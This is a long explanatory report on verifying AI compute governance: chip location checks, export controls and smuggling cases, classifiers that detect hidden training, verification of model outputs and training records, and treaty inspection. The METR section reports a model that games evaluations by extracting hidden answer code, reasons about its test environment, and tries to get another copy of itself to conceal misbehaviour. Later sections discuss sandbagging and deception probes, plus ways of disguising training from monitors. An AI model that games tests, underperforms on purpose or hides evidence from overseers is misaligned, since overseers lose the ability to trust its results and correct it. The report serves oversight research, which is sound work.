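Location checks are closer to practical use than metering because they rely on the simple physical limit that no signal travels faster than light (300 kilometres per millisecond). A trusted server sends the chip a random challenge, the chip signs it with its secret key, and the server times the reply to calculate how far away the chip could be at most.

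Suppose an exporter has a licence to send chips to Singapore. If a server there queries a chip and receives a reply within two milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 600 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 300 kilometres. A chip in Shanghai, roughly 3,800 kilometres away, could not reply in less than about 25 milliseconds. The owner can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive sooner, so a fast reply shows that the chip is nearby. A slow reply may only mean that the network is congested.

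One engineering study that Ansari cites estimated that setting up and running such a system, with several dozen servers, would cost under $1 million over several years. H100s already have a secure area that could sign the replies. The system is harder to fool than satellite positioning, but it verifies the location of the secret key, not of the chip. Someone who extracted the key could have another machine near the server reply in the chip's place. Ansari therefore rates software checks as near-term and checks built into strongly tamper-resistant hardware as requiring R&D.

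### Licences that can switch a chip off

Officials could use a location check to learn that a chip has gone missing, and an off-switch to disable it. Petrie's security blocks would serve as both meters and off-switches, because a chip without a valid licence would stop working. In a milder version called offline licensing, the chip falls to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. A smuggled cluster of 100,000 chips would then do the work of 1,000. Intel has already set a commercial precedent by selling processors with features that customers pay to unlock.

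The political obstacles are greater than the technical ones. A country that imported such chips would have to accept that a foreign government could shut down its data centres during a dispute. Some designers have proposed that a majority of a group of governments should have to approve a licence. They have not settled who would join the group, who would keep the keys, or what would happen if a member failed to respond. Even FlexHEG's designers thought that their original idea of fully automatic compliance checks on the chip was unlikely to be feasible, partly because states would see it as a violation of sovereignty.

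A government could also use off-switches against domestic opponents, and established AI companies could press regulators to deny licences to their competitors. A power to disable chips therefore needs the kind of review and appeal that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose for emergency orders.

### How long the hardware would take

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and another 4 years to get enough of the new chips into use. If development began in April 2026, when his paper appeared, enough of them would be in use sometime between late 2031 and spring 2034. Older chips without the mechanisms would still be running in the meantime.

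The influence that makes such a requirement possible may not last that long. China is investing heavily in its own chip industry, and training methods are becoming less dependent on large clusters. In Ansari's pessimistic scenario, these changes end the opportunity to impose the requirement by about 2032, and in his optimistic one by about 2036. The dates are rough judgements, but in the pessimistic scenario only the fastest development schedule would finish in time.

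Ansari's central finding is that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature. A domestic regulator can start with billing records, identity checks and the power to cut off customers. Rival states cannot rely on each other's companies to report honestly, so they would want on-chip meters, proofs of training, sealed processors and off-switches, all of which require R&D. Two important exceptions are on-site inspection and controls on the chip supply chain, which Ansari also places at the core of a treaty and which are at least partly available now. States could begin an agreement with inspectors and add hardware checks later.

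Ansari warns legislators not to pass laws that depend on mechanisms nobody has built, because unenforceable rules damage a regulator's credibility. He wants them to fund the research first.

### Ways around hardware controls

Dangerous models could stay below a compute threshold even if regulators measured computation perfectly, because better training methods, distillation and fine-tuning reduce the computation needed to build them. Fine-tuning, which means retraining a finished model for a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1% of the computation of the original run. Regulators could lower the threshold, but it would then cover a great deal of harmless academic and commercial work.

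Developers can also spread training over many sites. Training normally requires chips to exchange data constantly over very fast connections, so developers put them in one building, but newer methods need far less communication. The sites used to train INTELLECT-1 with such a method synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Startups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections. A proposed limit on the speed of connections between chips would also be less effective, since some methods need only about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth.

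These models are still small compared with those that concern regulators. By the 6 × P × D formula, a model with 10 billion weights would need about 1,700 trillion tokens of text to reach 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times as many as a trillion-weight model. It is unclear whether distributed training can keep pace with the frontier. If it can, a regulator would have no single site to find or switch off. Mueller, a sceptic whom Ansari discusses, argues that AI computing is just distributed computing, and that governing it would require an unrealistic degree of control over computers in general.

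People who tamper with chips in their possession also threaten hardware controls. Ansari divides them into three groups. Commercial companies would mostly attack software and firmware, and existing security features can largely stop these attacks. Well-funded criminal groups could manipulate a chip's voltage or deduce its secrets from its power use. Governments have laboratories that can open a chip and edit its circuits with a beam of ions. The H100's current security features protect cloud customers from one another but do not protect the chip from a physical attack by its owner.

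Ansari replies that governance hardware need not be tamper-proof. To deter companies and criminals, it only has to make cheating cost more than complying. For governments, tampering only has to leave traces that inspectors can find later, because training requires too many chips to edit one at a time.

A simple calculation supports him. Suppose a state alters 1,000 of its 100,000 chips, and inspectors open a random sample of 300 and always recognise an altered one. The chance that they find at least one is:

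1 − 0.99^300 = 0.95

A thousand H100s would need about eight years to perform 10^26 FLOP, so a state that wanted to train a frontier model in secret would have to alter many more chips, at a higher risk of discovery. But this reasoning does not cover smuggled chips, whose owners will not present them for inspection. It also does not fully answer Ansari's more serious worry, that governments could insert a hidden flaw at the design stage or in the factory. Every chip from that production run would have the same flaw, so comparing them with one another would not reveal it.

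### Changing American rules on sales to China

Among controls on AI chips, export controls have the longest record in practice. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration extended licensing worldwide through the AI Diffusion Rule. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes its three tiers. Eighteen allies could buy chips almost freely, most other countries faced caps on the number they could buy, and countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, could buy none. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of some closed models.

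The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, which it called overly complex and bureaucratic, but it did not formally rescind most of the rule until November 2026. For about 18 months, companies could not be sure which provisions still applied, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

US policy on direct sales to China has also shifted. By December 2026 the US government was allowing Nvidia to sell H200 chips there case by case, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The H200 is one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Some members of Congress wanted stricter limits, but in 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, persuaded Congress to drop one such measure, the Gain AI Act, from the annual defence bill. A year later lawmakers put similar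 restrictions into the next defence bill, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). One, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

These reversals make it hard to judge what consistent controls would achieve. In 2025 *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* called the controls mostly successful and reported that most assessments found relatively little diversion of chips. Of the other researchers whom Ansari cites, one describes Chinese chip makers as generations behind in key areas, while another says some of their chips approach parity with recent Western designs. According to a game-theoretic study, very strict controls can give the rival country more reason to develop its own chips, while lax ones invite evasion. The controls can therefore slow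 China's access to computing power and still shorten the time the United States has this kind of influence.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that cannot buy restricted chips may be able to rent them in another country. Until November 2026, American rules dealt mainly with where a chip was, not who used it over the internet. The Commerce Department then issued a rule to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips in third countries. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had described this aim before the rule was issued.

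The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The same applies if the customer's ultimate parent company is based there, so a Chinese firm cannot avoid the rule by renting through a foreign subsidiary. Data centres that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion, with an exception for American companies that operate there.

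"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800 and the limit is about 760 H100s:

12,000,000 / (989 × 16) = 758

At 40% utilisation, that many chips would take about a year to perform 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years to perform 10^26. The limit is therefore low enough to prevent frontier training at a single site. Officials also add together data centres that share work over a network. A company could still rent smaller amounts from separate operators, but it would need more than 130 operators to match a cluster of 100,000 H100s. Splitting work this way is more practical for running finished models than for training new ones, because copies of a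 model can answer requests independently.

Enforcement depends on what exporters and data centres know about their customers, so the rule makes identity checks much more important. It may also test the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls and must interpret a rule that others drafted. BIS stated in its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026), that he had never seen that happen before.

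### Smuggling cases and the missing total

Other buyers have allegedly obtained the chips themselves. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with illegally sending $2.5 billion worth of American servers and AI technology to China, according to a Chinese-language report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik (2026) that drew partly on NBC. In June the Commerce Department announced that it had closed a loophole that let chips reach embargoed countries through third countries.

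In a second case, The Business Times reports that American prosecutors are investigating whether Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer, took part in smuggling Nvidia products to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The Information separately reports more than $7 billion in Nvidia chip sales to China connected with a former Megaspeed executive.

These values come from particular allegations and can't be added up to get the number of chips diverted, because the cases may overlap, courts have yet to test the claims, and undetected shipments are missing. But even one case could matter. The $2.5 billion alleged in one case would buy 62,500 chips at an assumed $40,000 each, including each chip's share of the server. If they all performed like H100s and reached a single site, they could carry out 10^26 FLOP in about 46 days. If prosecutors prove that amount, it will be hard to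 keep describing diversion as insignificant.

Researchers can also look for smuggling in customs data. Ansari describes work that compares recorded shipments through intermediary countries with a model of trade without the controls. An unexplained rise in shipments may point to a country where traders re-export chips. But customs categories cover many kinds of electronics, so this method is better at identifying suspicious routes than at counting AI chips.

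### The Chip Security Act

Eight U.S. House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to have chip makers help find diverted chips. The bill would require manufacturers to equip AI chips with location-verification technology before exporting them, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three kinds of check that the bill as drafted allows: inspections of facilities, statements by companies, and signals from the chips. The choice matters because a company's statement adds little if the company is involved in smuggling, while a chip that must signal its location when it comes online gives officials evidence that does not rely on the company's word.

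The dispute over feasibility has mostly been about the signals. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account. Independent experts told Reuters in 2025 that the technology was available and that Nvidia's chips already contained much of it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says working prototypes exist on H100s.

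Some supporters have a commercial interest too. Sputnik noted that three security companies that wrote to Congress in favour of the bill develop location technology themselves. But Ansari's near-term rating and the low cost estimate he cites suggest that basic checks are possible. The industry's objection is stronger if it means that nobody has yet tested these checks on millions of chips against determined smugglers.

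The bill leaves out the most intrusive mechanisms. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the draft excludes consumer hardware, does not require kill switches, and prohibits features that could disable a chip without due process. The draft postpones decisions on measures such as slowing a chip down until a feasibility study is complete. If the final law keeps these limits, officials may learn that a chip has been moved but will still have to recover it or prosecute whoever moved it.

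The bill was close to becoming law in early December 2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) published the negotiated text of the annual defence bill on 8 December. The next day The Business Times reported that the House's final version contained the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and a third export-control bill, the Match Act. Congress was on track to pass the defence bill within days.

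### Nvidia's own tracking software

Without waiting for the law to pass, Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that smaller cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software, introduced in 2025, lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*, reports that the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips and that BIS audits use its records. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery.

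The software estimates location from communication delays and from data that servers report about themselves, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The commercial use of this form of location checking is strong evidence that it is feasible, but much weaker evidence that it stops smuggling. Nvidia has declined to say whether the technology could do so. The new requirement covers one group of customers, and the chips now enrolled would fill only one large training cluster.

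A smuggler would also have no reason to run the software on a stolen chip. But the chip would disappear from the original buyer's records, and an auditor could ask that buyer where it went. The system therefore works best if Nvidia enrols every chip at sale and someone promptly investigates any chip that stops reporting.

Foster told MIT Technology Review that he would go further and introduce a bill in 2027 requiring a licence to operate an advanced chip, with a check before the chip could connect, according to Newsroom America. Smugglers could not avoid that requirement by leaving out the tracking software. But the chip itself would have to enforce the licence, and Ansari lists this among the mechanisms that still require R&D. The requirement also would not affect chips already in use unless Nvidia could add the check through an update.

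## Experiments on checking computations and measuring models

An overseer who knows where the chips are still has to find out what they are computing and what the resulting model can do. Researchers have tested tools for both tasks, mostly in 2025 and 2026. Checks on computation have worked well in small trials, but measurements of the newest models have become harder to interpret.

### Recognising training from power and other signals

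Training a model takes about three times as much computation per token as running it, because the chips must also calculate how to adjust every weight. Sensors can detect the difference without revealing the model or its data. A regulator might therefore be able to use a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories, to determine whether a data centre is training a model.

In *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on sensor readings from 3,430 jobs on an MIT supercomputer to tell which kind of model each job involved. Every job was deep learning, so the experiment could not show whether a classifier can separate AI training from other work. The sensors covered only the GPUs (the chips that do most AI computation), not the network, and nobody was trying to hide anything. The experiment's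 95% accuracy figure reached governance writing through *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of how cloud providers could help regulators. Ansari overstates this evidence by reporting that classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, using data on power and network traffic.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether a classifier could detect AI training that someone was trying to hide. They ran 162 kinds of work on nine types of GPU and recorded readings that the chips already provide once a second, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. Over five rounds, they disguised training in 20 ways and improved the classifier in response. On types of disguise it had never seen, the classifier was right 92% of the time on average. It did worst when the evader had studied an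 earlier version of it. Training spread over several GPUs was easier to recognise, at 99.6% or better even when disguised. This is encouraging because frontier training needs many thousands of GPUs, although the largest test used only eight.

The classifier mistook about 3% of other work for training. In a data centre with 100,000 GPUs, none of them used for training, that rate would produce about 3,000 false alarms at any moment, so an overseer would have to look for signs that persist over time and across many chips.

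An operator who controls a machine's software can make it report false readings, so other researchers have put sensors outside the chip. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and took ten million measurements a second. The four disguises they tried slowed training by 28% to 69%, even when they hid the workload.

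In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used the same kind of probe to record the GPU's permitted work, then had a program flag anything else, rather than teaching the program what training looks like. The program caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. This method depends heavily on the original recording. If inspectors forget to record a permitted task, the program raises constant alarms during that task, which at least reveals the mistake. If the operator corrupts the recording, the program can miss hidden training without raising any alarm.

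Inspectors may only be able to measure power at the cable that supplies a whole building. During training, thousands of chips alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls at the same rate. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found in simulations that a meter taking two readings a second could detect this rhythm. The most effective way of disguising the rhythm escaped most five-minute checks but few day-long ones. In small training runs, it also required 93% to 267% more computation to reach the same result. The meter detects the rhythm rather than training itself, so other equipment with a similar power cycle would also set it off.

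| Experiment | Sensor | Undisguised training | Hardest disguise tested | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | The chip's own readings | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% detected | Nine GPU types |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Probe on the GPU's power cables | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule | One GPU |
| Kimpson | The same kind of probe, plus a recording of permitted work | At least 99.9% detected | At least 99.9% detected | One GPU running a small model |
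| Kimpson and colleagues | Power meter for a whole data centre | At least 96% detected in five minutes | 27% detected in five minutes, at least 87% in a day | Simulated data |

Power readings are much less useful for measuring how much computation was done, which is what a compute threshold requires. The energy an operation uses depends on how the chip performs it, so the same power reading can correspond to many different amounts of computation. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), by the same three researchers, calculates β, the largest amount of hidden computation that a power reading cannot rule out, as a share of what the machine could do at full speed on its declared type of work. For Nvidia A100s, β was 1.16 in the worst case, and the researchers found a schedule of work that hid at least 0.41. When they assumed that the verifier could also rerun the declared work under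 known conditions, along with other favourable restrictions, β fell to 0.059.

Even the lowest figure would be enough to train a large model. If the same shares applied to a cluster of 100,000 H100s, an operator hiding 41% of capacity could reach 10^26 FLOP in about a month, and one hiding 5.9% could reach it in about 200 days. A power meter can therefore help show that a site is training something, but it cannot confirm that the operator stayed below a compute threshold.

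### Checking which model gave an answer

A regulator who approves a model also needs to know that the company is serving that model unaltered. Customers already have this problem. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models gave answers statistically inconsistent with the original weights.

The obvious way to check a computation is to run the model again and compare the answers, but they often differ even when everyone is honest. Chips round numbers as they calculate, and small changes in the order of the calculations change the rounding. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model given the same prompt 1,000 times produced 80 different answers, even though random sampling was turned off.

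Their own method allows for rounding. A language model writes one token at a time. It gives every possible next token a score, and the software then adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, a starting value that always produces the same sequence. The check has five steps:

1. The provider and the verifier agree on a seed, and the provider answers a prompt as usual.
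2. The verifier feeds the prompt and the finished answer into a trusted copy of the model. The copy can process all the tokens at once, which is faster than writing the answer again.
3. At each position, the verifier adds the same random numbers to the scores from the trusted copy.
4. The verifier subtracts the total for the provider's token from the highest total. The difference is zero if the provider's token is the one the copy would have picked.
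5. The verifier averages the differences over many tokens and compares the result with the range from runs known to be honest.

For a provider's token c, the difference d is:

d = max(sᵢ + T × gᵢ) − (s_c + T × g_c)

Here s is a token's score, g is its random number, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice. The maximum is over all possible tokens i. Suppose T is 1 and three tokens have scores of 5.00, 4.60 and 2.00 and random numbers of 0.38, 0.80 and 0.30. Their totals are 5.38, 5.40 and 2.30, so the verifier expects the second token. If the provider returned the first token instead, d would be 0.02, which rounding might explain, but for the third it would be 3.10, far too large for rounding.

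Karvonen and colleagues tried this on three models with 8 to 30 billion weights. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly when the provider was honest. When the provider substituted a compressed version that stored each weight in four bits, 300 tokens were enough to detect the change almost perfectly. Detecting subtler changes took thousands of tokens. For the largest model, the standard version of the test could not reliably detect a small change in temperature when the two sides used different hardware.

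A provider can instead save a compact record of the model's internal activity for the verifier to compare. One such method, *TOPLOC* (2025), detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision in its experiments. Such a record can expose a compressed model within a few tokens, but *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) points out that it shows only that the model processed the text, not that the model wrote it.

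Cryptographic proofs give stronger guarantees but are far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights. At that rate, proving a 500-token answer would take about 15 days.

The faster methods require the verifier to have the weights, so they suit open-weight models, companies checking their own services, and regulators with a confidential copy. Customers of a closed model have to rely on the provider's labels. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 readings of the identifier that OpenAI attaches to its answers to show which configuration produced them. Over two months, the identifier changed for all six model names they followed, including names with a date that was supposed to fix the version. A new identifier may reflect only a minor server change,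 but an outsider cannot tell whether an earlier safety test still applies.

### Checking a training record

Proving how a developer trained a model is harder than checking the model's answers. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training lasts much longer, often involves chance, and builds each step on the one before. A false step early on could affect everything that follows.

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) built software that records training as it proceeds. At each weight update, the software stores short fingerprints of the data and of the weights before and after the update. It links each entry cryptographically to the previous one, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. It also repeats a random 1% of the updates to check that they produce the recorded result.

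Repeating so few updates works for the same reason as opening a sample of chips to look for tampering: a developer would usually have to falsify many updates to make a difference. With 500 false updates, the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − 0.99^500 = 0.993

In Liu and Sharma's experiments, their software detected undeclared data almost every time there was enough of it, judging by earlier research, to corrupt a model. For models with up to 2 billion weights, the software added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use. When Ansari reviewed proofs of training in April 2026, he found no working prototype. Liu and Sharma's system is a substantial advance, although a trillion-weight model would be 500 times as large as the largest of these models.

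The system is much less convincing against a developer determined to cheat. The record-keeping software runs on the developer's own computers, and Liu and Sharma assume the developer cannot forge or alter it. They designed it to make published research more reliable, and a developer evading a law or treaty might try much harder to break it.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes a way for rival states to check a training run without relying on the developer's machines. The operator would give the complete training record to a data centre that both sides trust, which would rerun parts of the training. Chips could also save occasional snapshots of the weights, so inspectors could check that the record matches what the chips did. This could verify almost everything about the declared run, including the data and the model's design, but the operator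 would have to hand over some of its most valuable secrets. The method also would not reveal a second run at another site.

### Measuring a model that cheats

An overseer cannot determine what a model can do from even a perfect record of its training. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, estimates a model's abilities with a measure called the time horizon. It gives the model software tasks that take skilled people different lengths of time, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

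In June 2026 METR could not get a robust estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The estimate depended mostly on how METR counted those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
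|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

None of these ways to score a cheating attempt is clearly right. Counting it as a failure may understate the model's ability, since the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model for finding a loophole instead of for the skill being tested. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

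METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores. The conclusion is plausible, but OpenAI supplied those scores and had to approve the published account.

METR also saw the model reason about the test environment, and OpenAI told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught and disclosed this behaviour. But if a later model shows less misbehaviour, it may be either better behaved or better at avoiding detection, and METR says that ordinary testing before release cannot determine which. This is a practical example of the theoretical limit on behavioural tests.

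### Hidden differences in effort

A model can also make a test misleading by performing below its ability. If a model quietly put less effort into safety research than into other work, someone who saw only its results on safety tasks would think it lacked ability.

Evaluators could look for such a difference by giving a model matched tasks, describing some as safety research and others as research to make AI more capable, and comparing the scores. They would not need to see the model's weights, but they would have to guess which descriptions affect its effort. The comparison would not detect a model that held back equally in both versions.

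### Detecting deception from internal activity

White-box probes might detect hidden behaviour more directly. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which probes caught 95% to 99% of strategically deceptive answers in realistic scenarios, with false alarms on 1% of honest ones. In another experiment they cite, probes showed that a model's internal tendency to refuse a request fell sharply just before it answered, which nobody could have seen from the answer.

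These results are impressive, but false alarms would still be a serious problem if deception were rare. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, and a probe catches 97% of deceptive answers but also flags 1% of honest ones. Out of a million answers, it would correctly flag 970 and wrongly flag 9,990, so only about 9% of the flagged answers would be deceptive. An overseer could use the probe to choose which answers to examine more closely, but not to prove that a particular answer was deceptive.

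The researchers also needed the model's weights, recordings of its internal activity, and a separate set of examples to test the probes. Seth and Sankarapu note that current rules do not give independent verifiers this access. The examples may be the hardest part to reproduce for a new model. Researchers can label an answer as deceptive when they set up the situation themselves, but it is much less clear how to label deception that a model develops on its own.

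### Unwilling customers, developers and states

How far these results apply outside the laboratory depends on who controls the equipment. Rahman and Tajdari distinguish customers who rent chips from operators who run them. A customer controls its own programs but not the provider's sensors, so the experiments on detecting training apply most directly to cloud providers checking their customers. Providers could use these classifiers now if they treat an alarm as a reason to ask questions, not as proof of a violation.

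A developer with its own data centre could falsify the chip readings, refuse to share the weights, or interfere with the software that keeps the training record. An overseer would need its own sensors, supervised baseline recordings and a secure copy of the model. Successful laboratory experiments show what the overseer could learn with that access, but the overseer would usually need legal power to get it. With that power, a regulator could treat refusal as a violation, even if it never found out what the developer was hiding.

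The evidence that detection works is weakest for a hostile state. In most of these experiments, the researchers invented both the disguises and the detectors, and Kimpson and colleagues did not test an operator who adapts to the detector. A state could spend far more on finding a weakness and would keep its best method secret. But disguise might slow down a state's training. If the extra computation that Kimpson and colleagues found in small runs also applied at the frontier, a 29-day training run would take 56 to 106 days on the same chips, which would give inspectors more time to notice it. A state might find it easier to train at a secret site, where inspectors have no sensors.

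## Comparisons with arms control and proposals for checking treaties on AI

A government has good reason to hesitate before limiting its AI work by treaty, because a rival could promise the same and then train models at a secret site. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) explain that a country that cheats keeps most of the benefits of a more capable model, while the risk of a catastrophe falls on everyone. Each government may therefore race ahead even if all of them would rather stop together. If governments could check on one another, each could agree to limits on the condition that the others keep to them too.

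*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a University of Oxford study, cites the Cold War, when new ways of checking missiles gave the superpowers more agreements to choose from and eventually helped them conclude the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. Each side could already watch the other by satellite, but the treaty also let inspectors visit missile sites. Satellites cannot show what chips are computing, so a country that promised to limit its AI work would have to help prove that it was doing so.

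### What a treaty could limit

A treaty on chips could require states to declare how many they have and where, or it could restrict who may buy them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes letting states import advanced chips only if an international agency has certified their regulation of frontier AI. A treaty on training could forbid runs above a compute threshold. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), also at MIRI, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict dangerous research and the scale of training but leave people free to use current AI applications. A treaty on release could require each model to pass agreed tests before deployment.

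Inspectors need to know where chips are to enforce a limit on them. A limit on training also requires them to know what the chips have computed, and a rule on release requires proof that the model in use is the one they tested. Scher and Thiergart look for ways to check each of these. They would prefer a treaty under which states approved a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, before anyone built the system. They use the size of training runs as a substitute because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to judge such arguments.

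### Inspectors, cameras and secure chips

Scher and Thiergart assume the cheater is a government willing to spend billions of dollars. They want verification to make cheating many times harder, for example by stretching a forbidden training run to more than 100 times its normal length. A 29-day run would then take about eight years. Forcing a cheater to disguise a run's power use falls far short of this target, since even the most demanding disguise in Kimpson and colleagues' experiments less than quadrupled the computation. But several weaker measures may work well together.

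The table sets their low-technology methods beside the high-technology ones. The readiness estimates date from November 2024.

| What inspectors check | Low-technology methods | High-technology methods | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | A chip registry; inspectors who count chips; cameras and seals | Chips that report their own location; a secure processor attached to each chip | Inspections almost at once; registry in under a year; tamper-evident chips in one to five years; secure location reports in at least two |
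| Whether chips are training a large model | Activity logs; slow connections between groups of chips | Rerunning jobs in a data centre both sides trust; secure processors that record each chip's work | Slow connections need minor changes to existing technology; one secure processor could be ready for fitting in under two years |
| Whether a test used the real model | Interviews with staff; whistleblower programmes | A sealed computing environment that runs only code both sides have approved | Simple versions soon, but perhaps not secure against a state |

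Counting chips is the most practical of these methods. Each country would declare its data centres and the chips in them, and inspectors would visit to check a random sample. If a country could move chips between visits, inspectors would add cameras and watch the exits. New chips are easier to track than old ones because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, and inspectors could start there. However, millions of AI chips already exist, and Scher and Thiergart know of no central record of them.

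One proposal is to track chips instead of searching for secret data centres. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, few of which hold AI chips, and a government could hide some AI chips among ordinary computers. A search might work for sites with more than 50,000 AI chips, but a state evading a treaty could spread its training over many smaller sites. Inspectors might therefore have to monitor sites with only about 5,000 chips.

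Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can check how the chips are used by accounting for their computing time. The operator logs every job, inspectors rerun a sample, and the operator then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. Alternatively, inspectors could make sure that chips work in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. Each group could still answer users' questions, which takes little outside communication, but the groups could not efficiently exchange the much larger updates that training involves. Inspectors would need access to the equipment but not to anyone's code. The limit on outside connections would have to be very strict to stop newer training methods that need little communication.

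Tests of models are the hardest to check. A sealed environment could confirm that the developer had not substituted a weaker model, without either side having to reveal its secrets. But MIRI's *Summary* of the work, published in March 2026, concedes that AI abilities are still growing faster than evaluators' capacity to test them, so two governments could agree on which model they had tested and still not know whether it was dangerous.

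### How far access can replace technology

Scher and Thiergart concede that most of the methods they review need years of research, but they think states could probably verify many agreements even if they had to do so very soon. They argue that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. This is convincing for locating chips, since an inspector with a camera can do much of what a location-reporting chip would do. Access also helps with monitoring training, since inspectors who see the code for some jobs can match power readings to known work. It helps least with detecting a model's hidden objectives, which are no easier to see from inside the data centre.

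Access also depends on political will. Scher and Thiergart assume a worldwide response as strong as the American reaction to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they do not cover how states would punish a violation. MIRI believes that building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone, so it has a strong motive to find that a halt is workable. The claim that inspections could begin quickly is still reasonable, because states have accepted similar monitoring under nuclear weapons treaties. But it only shows what governments could do if they wanted an agreement badly enough.

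### The Oxford study

Harack and colleagues ask whether verification would work even if trends in technology and politics made it harder. They make four pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency.
- Better algorithms rapidly increase what a given amount of computation can achieve.
- Armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work.
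- Treaties may have to cover even that secret work in detail, without exposing it.

They then examine five families of agreement, with these results:

| Family | Example | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Transfer resources | Sharing AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
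| Pool resources | A joint international project | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detecting and responding to emergencies in computer systems | No | Maybe |
| Regulate | Rules on data-centre computations | No | Yes |
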